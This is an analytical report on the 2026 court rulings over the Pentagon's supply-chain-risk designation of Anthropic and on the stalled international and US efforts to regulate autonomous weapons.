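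Government lawyers had meanwhile dropped the broadest reading of the measures. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, another law firm's summary, they told the court that contractors could use Claude in work for other customers. They said the section 3252 designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system.

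The injunction was a sign that other suppliers could probably argue in public for limits on lethal uses without losing all their federal business. It was only temporary, and it did not entitle them to a Pentagon contract.

### The refusal of a stay on 8 April

Anthropic had also asked the appeals court in Washington to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Three judges refused on 8 April. In their order, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology" during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

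The refusal was similar to a defeat in practice, although it was not a finding that the designation was lawful. The designation stayed in force for the five and a half months until the judgment, while the Pentagon moved its work elsewhere. A supplier in this position could eventually win and find that its customer had gone. Anthropic was valuable enough to bear this, though it told the San Francisco court that the measures challenged there could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A small company that earned most of its money from defence might have had to give in within weeks.

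### Lin's judgment of 27 August

Lin decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favour in her 59-page final judgment. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process (fair notice and a chance to respond) and misused section 3252.

For its retaliation claim, Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin found direct evidence of this in the government's words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and Michael had counted its hostility "through the press" as part of the risk in his memorandum. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms in silence. Lin found that it had not proved this, partly because the Pentagon had worked with the same two restrictions for two years, had praised Claude and had raised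 no security concern until the dispute became public.

The government's lawyers weakened its case by saying the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever rights the Pentagon had under the contract. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic would have received the designation even if it had accepted "all lawful uses". If so, its refusal of that term cannot fully explain the designation.

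Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin thought the answer was obvious and treated the hesitation as a warning of where the government's argument could lead.

On due process, Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the measures took effect. A reply could have corrected Michael's main fear, that the company could disable Claude during an operation, which was a mistake about the technology. The Pentagon made that claim in Michael's court declaration of 17 March and dropped it in his next, on 24 March, which discussed only the risk from new versions.

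She found no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage. The Pentagon had audited Anthropic's existing technology for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It was also talking to the company about using Mythos, which she found hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its software.

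Hegseth had skipped required steps as well. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the one in the file came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law also requires the secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his letters to six committees. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to bar contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic.

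Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, mainly because it had supported the point with only passing references. Lin also ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She set aside Hegseth's measures and approved a permanent injunction, which still lets the Pentagon end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He agreed that "national security" should not end judicial review, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which her judgment allows, but a weaker reason for the label. The Pentagon's best reply was that changing its own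 supplier would not remove Claude from its contractors' products. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors, and that she found no explanation in the record of why those rules were inadequate.

If her reading of section 3252 stands, a supplier can openly refuse lethal uses without becoming a supply chain risk under that law. It should then keep its other customers even if it loses the contract.

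### The Washington ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority began with the meaning of "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, gives the definitions. To manipulate a product is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny a function is to decline to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and so controls how it behaves. If it trained a version to refuse some military task, it would be arranging the product's operation to deny the Pentagon a function.

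The judges accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote switch for models in service. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a guide to the opinion, also reports the judges' reply that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

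This argument rests on the leverage Anthropic actually had, which was its control over future models. Michael's memorandum had also raised that risk, as a secondary concern. It is less clear why such control calls for a security designation, because the Pentagon can refuse a version that fails its tests and any supplier can decline to sell.

The law also required Hegseth to consider milder measures. The majority accepted that he had preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. It also held that any error in giving notice was harmless, because Anthropic had replied to the supporting documents the Pentagon sent on 19 March and Hegseth had still refused, on 3 June, to change his mind. This reasoning seems too generous to the Pentagon, because officials are usually easier to persuade before they have publicly announced a decision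 and called it final.

Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's free-speech reasoning at length. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the two. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January. The Pentagon acted only when Amodei refused the contract term. The judges thought Hegseth's post was also about that refusal, despite its insults.

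This ruling is much more dangerous than the other for a supplier that wants to limit lethal uses. Suppose a company sells mapping software that it updates every month, and its licence forbids using the maps to choose targets for air strikes. Under the majority's definitions, the company can deny the Pentagon a function because it can arrange how the next update works. Its honesty about the restriction would not protect it. A company with no red lines in its contract could face the same argument if its model refuses certain requests, because training produces those refusals. A supplier that sells a finished product and never updates it would be safer.

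The Pentagon's agreement may not be enough to preserve a company's limits either. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two restrictions for two years before treating them as a risk. A later defense secretary who found OpenAI's limits on surveillance inconvenient could treat them the same way.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" without considering the words around it. The law lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". A general word at the end of such a list normally covers things similar to the ones before it. If a sign bans "knives, guns and other items", few people would think it bans umbrellas. She concluded that the law covers intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

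She also reasoned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat itself. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, she did not need to decide whether it was also retaliation for speech.

Her reading fits the rest of the list better. It also gives "maliciously" some effect, since under the majority's reading the government could usually avoid proving malice by calling the same conduct manipulation. The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "an adversary" in the older one, which suggests that it meant this law to reach further. But a law can cover more people without covering more kinds of conduct. An American company that hid malicious code in its product would be "any person" and would still be acting deceptively.

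### How far do the two courts really disagree?

Anthropic could win one case and lose the other because the two statutes define "supply chain risk" differently. The Washington majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. It therefore left her ruling intact while upholding a designation that her ruling does not remove.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts looked at the same post by Hegseth, the same essay by Amodei and the same few days in February. Lin concluded that public criticism was a main cause of the punishment, while Katsas and Rao attributed the punishment to a failed negotiation.

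The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an order for contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. A contract dispute with the Pentagon doesn't explain why the arts endowment should stop using Claude. The Washington judges reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its own supply chain, which is closer to an ordinary decision not to buy. They also required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, whereas Lin found that speech was a substantial motive and required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway.

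The majority's timeline persuasively explains why the Pentagon acted when it did, but not why it used a security designation. A customer who loses a negotiation usually buys from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin's account explains the designation better, though her view that the refusal alone would not have led to it is an inference about a situation that never arose.

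### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier cases and with Lin's judgment.

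The petition quickly attracted support from the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe the threats it had in mind. That criticism supports Henderson, but it may not persuade judges who give priority to a law's text.

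Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, though full courts rarely rehear cases decided by a panel. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they are better evidence of how the court rules when it rehears a case than of how often it agrees to rehear one. The court had not yet decided on the rehearing petition when he wrote on 20 November.

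The government appealed against Lin's March injunction on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. Lin's final judgment in August has since replaced the injunction, so the appeal probably serves little purpose now. Bot Mutiny's October account mentions no appeal against the final judgment, though it cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals.

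A decision to rehear the Washington case would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but it would not by itself lift the designation. Anthropic would have to win the rehearing or persuade the full court to suspend the designation in the meantime. Until one of those happens, Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

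## What rules do governments set for autonomous weapons?

The contract limits that survived the dispute are weak because the Pentagon, as the customer, can usually decide what they mean. Much of the coverage therefore criticized the use of a company's limits as a substitute for missing public rules. In March the Brennan Center wrote that Congress had "done very little" about the military's use of AI. Amodei had similarly argued that the law had not "caught up".

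Few rules have been written specifically for autonomous weapons. No treaty bans or restricts them as a class, and no American statute raised in the dispute requires a person to approve each attack. International humanitarian law still applies, as it does to every weapon, and the Pentagon has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. But there is no binding rule specific to these weapons that the government using them cannot rewrite by itself. Governments could have started negotiating one in November 2026, but they put it off until at least 2028.

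### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW, the treaty behind the talks that Branka Marijan attended in 2017, has 128 member states. It consists of general terms and separate protocols on particular weapons, and a state is bound only by the protocols it accepts. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

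The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopts protocols by consensus. Its members include the United States, Russia, China and India, and a protocol they all accepted would probably affect more weapons than one written without them. But the consensus rule also lets the governments with the most to lose from a treaty block it.

A group of government experts does most of the detailed work. Its latest mandate, reproduced by the United Nations (2025), was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The experts could draft possible rules without deciding whether they would form a treaty, voluntary guidelines or something in between. Opponents of a treaty could therefore help with the drafting, but a finished text would not commit anyone to one.

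The group of experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result to diplomats later that month, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

### A definition, of a sort

Governments had argued for years about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. A broad definition could cover missile defences that navies have used for decades, while a narrow one could leave out nearly everything armies are likely to build.

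The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from December of that year, provisionally defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. This is close to the Pentagon's definition. The word "combination" could matter a great deal, because it might cover a targeting program together with the simple drones it directs, even though neither would qualify alone.

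Diplomats call their description of autonomous weapons a "characterization". In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the one in a July draft "workable and principled" and urged governments not to narrow it. The September report contains an agreed characterization. The American delegate said that agreement on one had "long eluded us". Italy's delegate thought the September version was broad enough for negotiators to refine later.

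Governments have now agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, but it is in a non-binding report, and no treaty yet defines them.

### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Under the experts' two-tier approach, governments would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law and regulate the others. For example, a drone that circled a town for days and attacked any warm object would probably be prohibited, because nobody could predict whom it would kill. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles would be regulated. Its crew might have to limit where and for how long it operated, and understand how it was likely to behave.

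France's delegate said the final report confirms this division. According to in den Bosch, the report also requires control and human judgement, lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and covers responsibility when something goes wrong.

The effect of the prohibited tier would depend on which weapons governments put in it. If it covers only weapons that can never be used lawfully, it bans what is already illegal, though naming those weapons and stopping companies from developing them could still be useful. The ICRC wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people. That would rule out a sentry gun that shoots at enemy soldiers crossing an empty stretch of border, even though existing law might allow it.

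The report the experts adopted was weaker than earlier drafts. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced "fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. The French delegate listed legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change the terms of its own mission among the topics left open. Both topics matter in rules for software that may be updated every few weeks.

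### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Russia objected to the agenda at the start of the week. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites Politico and NPR reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued their talks informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

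Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal's supporters gave up one part after another to try to win the support of Russia and the United States.

| Stage | Proposed task | What the change gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
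| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | A clear promise of new rules |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The assumption that the result would be a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any reference to binding force |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument | The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

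Delegates announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. A group of experts will report back in 2028. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. But by his account of the last hours, only Russia rejected the 2:00 a.m. text, reportedly because its delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States seems instead to have weakened the text earlier in the week.

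The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners fear. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a treaty. But that committee was told from the start to write a convention, while the mandate on autonomous weapons specifies only "an instrument". In 2028 any member could accept the whole text and still refuse to make it binding.

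Reactions depended on what people had expected. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement from Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcoming "a significant step forward". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a significant achievement but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. The members made some progress by moving from discussing elements to drafting an instrument, but they had spent three years on those elements and will now take about two more years without having settled the main disagreement.

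### Who wants a treaty?

Supporters of binding rules outnumber opponents, but the available counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, including 66 CCW members, just over half of the CCW's membership. On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The group wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Ziegler quotes a count of nearly 100 countries that had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban by the end of the conference.

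Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the main proposal before the conference. France and Germany signed the October call but were more flexible in Geneva, where France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts.

Russia opposed new rules most openly. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, though these countries were milder in public. In September, for example, the British delegate praised the experts' report and asked for a way forward that "can command broad support", which in practice excludes anything that Russia or the United States would reject.

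China's position was less clear. Its delegate welcomed the continued development of rules but committed only to a "mutually acceptable mandate". India wanted the group to keep deliberating, warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states live in "different security realities". The states that resist include several of those most likely to make and use these weapons, so simply counting supporters makes a treaty look closer than it is.

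### The General Assembly and other routes

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a decision. In late 2025, its resolution 80/57 called on the CCW's members to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution was not binding. The members completed the elements but did not agree to negotiate.

A majority of governments could now start negotiations in the General Assembly or at a separate conference, and Løvold thinks serious governments will have to negotiate outside the CCW. Other weapons treaties began this way, including the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated after failing to get a ban within the CCW. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

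Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against moving the talks on autonomous weapons out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) or splitting them between forums. Russia benefits from keeping them in the CCW because it has a veto there. South Africa's warning is harder to dismiss, because it wanted a mandate to negotiate and still thought the CCW was the most credible forum. Supporters of a treaty have to choose between strong rules that the main military powers may ignore and weaker rules that they might accept.

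### What Congress has enacted

American law mostly requires the Pentagon to tell Congress what it is doing. The Congressional Research Service identifies two provisions, both passed as part of annual defence bills:

- Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and to explain the reasons for it.
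- Section 1066 of the act for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report to the committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Neither provision forbids a weapon. If Hegseth removed the senior review from the directive, section 251 would require him to describe and justify the change to the committees, but it would not let them block it. The yearly report to the committees should tell members of Congress whether officials have approved any autonomous weapons, but the provision does not require a public report, so the public may not find out.

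As of April, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. The Congressional Research Service lists some related bills, including S. 1394 and H.R. 2894, two 2023 bills meant to keep autonomous systems from launching nuclear weapons. S. 4113, introduced in the Senate after the break with Anthropic, will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

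The defence bill for 2027 is a more likely route, since Congress passes one every year and used earlier ones to pass both existing provisions. The bill was still unfinished on 3 December, when lawmakers were considering adding stricter controls on chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write the existing directive's requirements into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer change them alone. Congress could also restrict money for particular weapons or uses of AI. Funding limits would give it influence because the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and similar systems for 2026, according to the Brennan Center.

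A statute would also change what AI companies' existing contracts allow. "Any lawful use" would automatically exclude whatever Congress banned, and a law requiring human control of every attack would make OpenAI's weak clause on autonomous weapons strict. Anthropic sought a similar result through negotiation, but only for its own product.

The Brennan Center also wants Congress to require testing before and during the use of risky AI, and to reverse the cuts that halved the staff of the Pentagon's main testing office. On surveillance, it recommends the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data about Americans without legal process. That would address Amodei's main example more directly than a restriction on Claude could, because the government would not have the records.

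### Is the 2024 White House memorandum still in force?

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI told agencies to take precautions such as testing systems for risks to privacy. But agencies could waive any safeguard that would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The memorandum was apparently still in force in March 2026, when the Brennan Center described it as one of the existing protections. In June Trump issued his own memorandum on AI in national security, which ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. A later presidential order overrides an earlier one where they conflict, so the 2024 safeguards may no longer apply. Rules made by the White House alone are weak because a new president can replace them without asking Congress.

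### What Trump and Xi were said to have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but that is a broad principle and not a rule about weapons.

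Even if Bessent described the conversation accurately, "involved" could mean very little. A commander who sends out a drone and lets it choose its own targets has been involved in a military decision. Directive 3000.09 already allows this, so the United States could keep such a promise without changing anything.

Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It had no legal force either, but both governments put it in writing, so each could cite the same wording to the other.

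### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

Russia's delegate said in September that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He said these weapons could reduce the harm of war. He accepted that humans must control them but wanted each state to decide how. The United States also largely favours national controls, according to Bot Mutiny.

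A commander who sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market cannot escape the duty to spare civilians by blaming its software. Existing law is much less specific about how well a commander must understand a weapon before using it, how long it may search for targets without supervision, or what to do when an update changes its behaviour. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* points to the underlying difficulty that users probably will not know exactly who or what the weapon will strike. A duty to verify targets is hard to apply if nobody knows what the target is until after the attack.

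The American delegate partly conceded this, saying that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. The United States wants to do that through guidance and voluntary exchanges between governments. Guidance might be enough if governments read it similarly, but Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches", and the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", can be interpreted in very different ways.

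### Would rivals comply, and could anyone check?

Governments that feel threatened worry that a treaty would restrain them but not their enemies. The mine ban gives them some reason to worry, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, announced in 2025 that they were leaving it. Ukraine would have a similar problem if it accepted limits on autonomous drones and Russia did not, because jamming could keep cutting Ukrainian pilots off from their drones while Russia's V2U flew on without a radio link.

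This is a better argument against a total ban than against all rules. An army gains little from a drone that cannot distinguish its own soldiers from the enemy's, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would weaken it less than a ban on all autonomy. The two-tier approach fits this reasoning because it would leave missile defences and many attacks on equipment in the regulated tier. The approach would still put a government at a disadvantage if a rival used crude drones against cities without caring whom they hit, but that government would need defences against the drones more than it would need crude drones of its own.

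Checking compliance would be difficult whatever the treaty covered. An inspector can count missile silos in a satellite image, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval. An army could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other one later. The same problem arises after an attack, as in the dispute over whether a Kargu-2 drone in Libya attacked without an operator's approval.

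Governments could require armies to record how each weapon selected its targets and who activated it, although a government that had broken the rules would be unlikely to hand over those records. Factories may be easier to watch than software. Stuart Russell's main fear was an attack by tens of thousands of small drones, and making that many requires parts, buyers and test sites that are hard to hide. But the same factories can make piloted drones, so inspectors could count a country's drones more easily than they could find out what the drones were allowed to do.

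Some weapons rules have worked without inspectors. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has none, yet armies have not made such lasers a regular weapon. But armies had little need for them, whereas demand for drones that can survive jamming is already strong. As the Geneva conference ended, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". By 2028, armies may have many more autonomous weapons that they do not want to give up.
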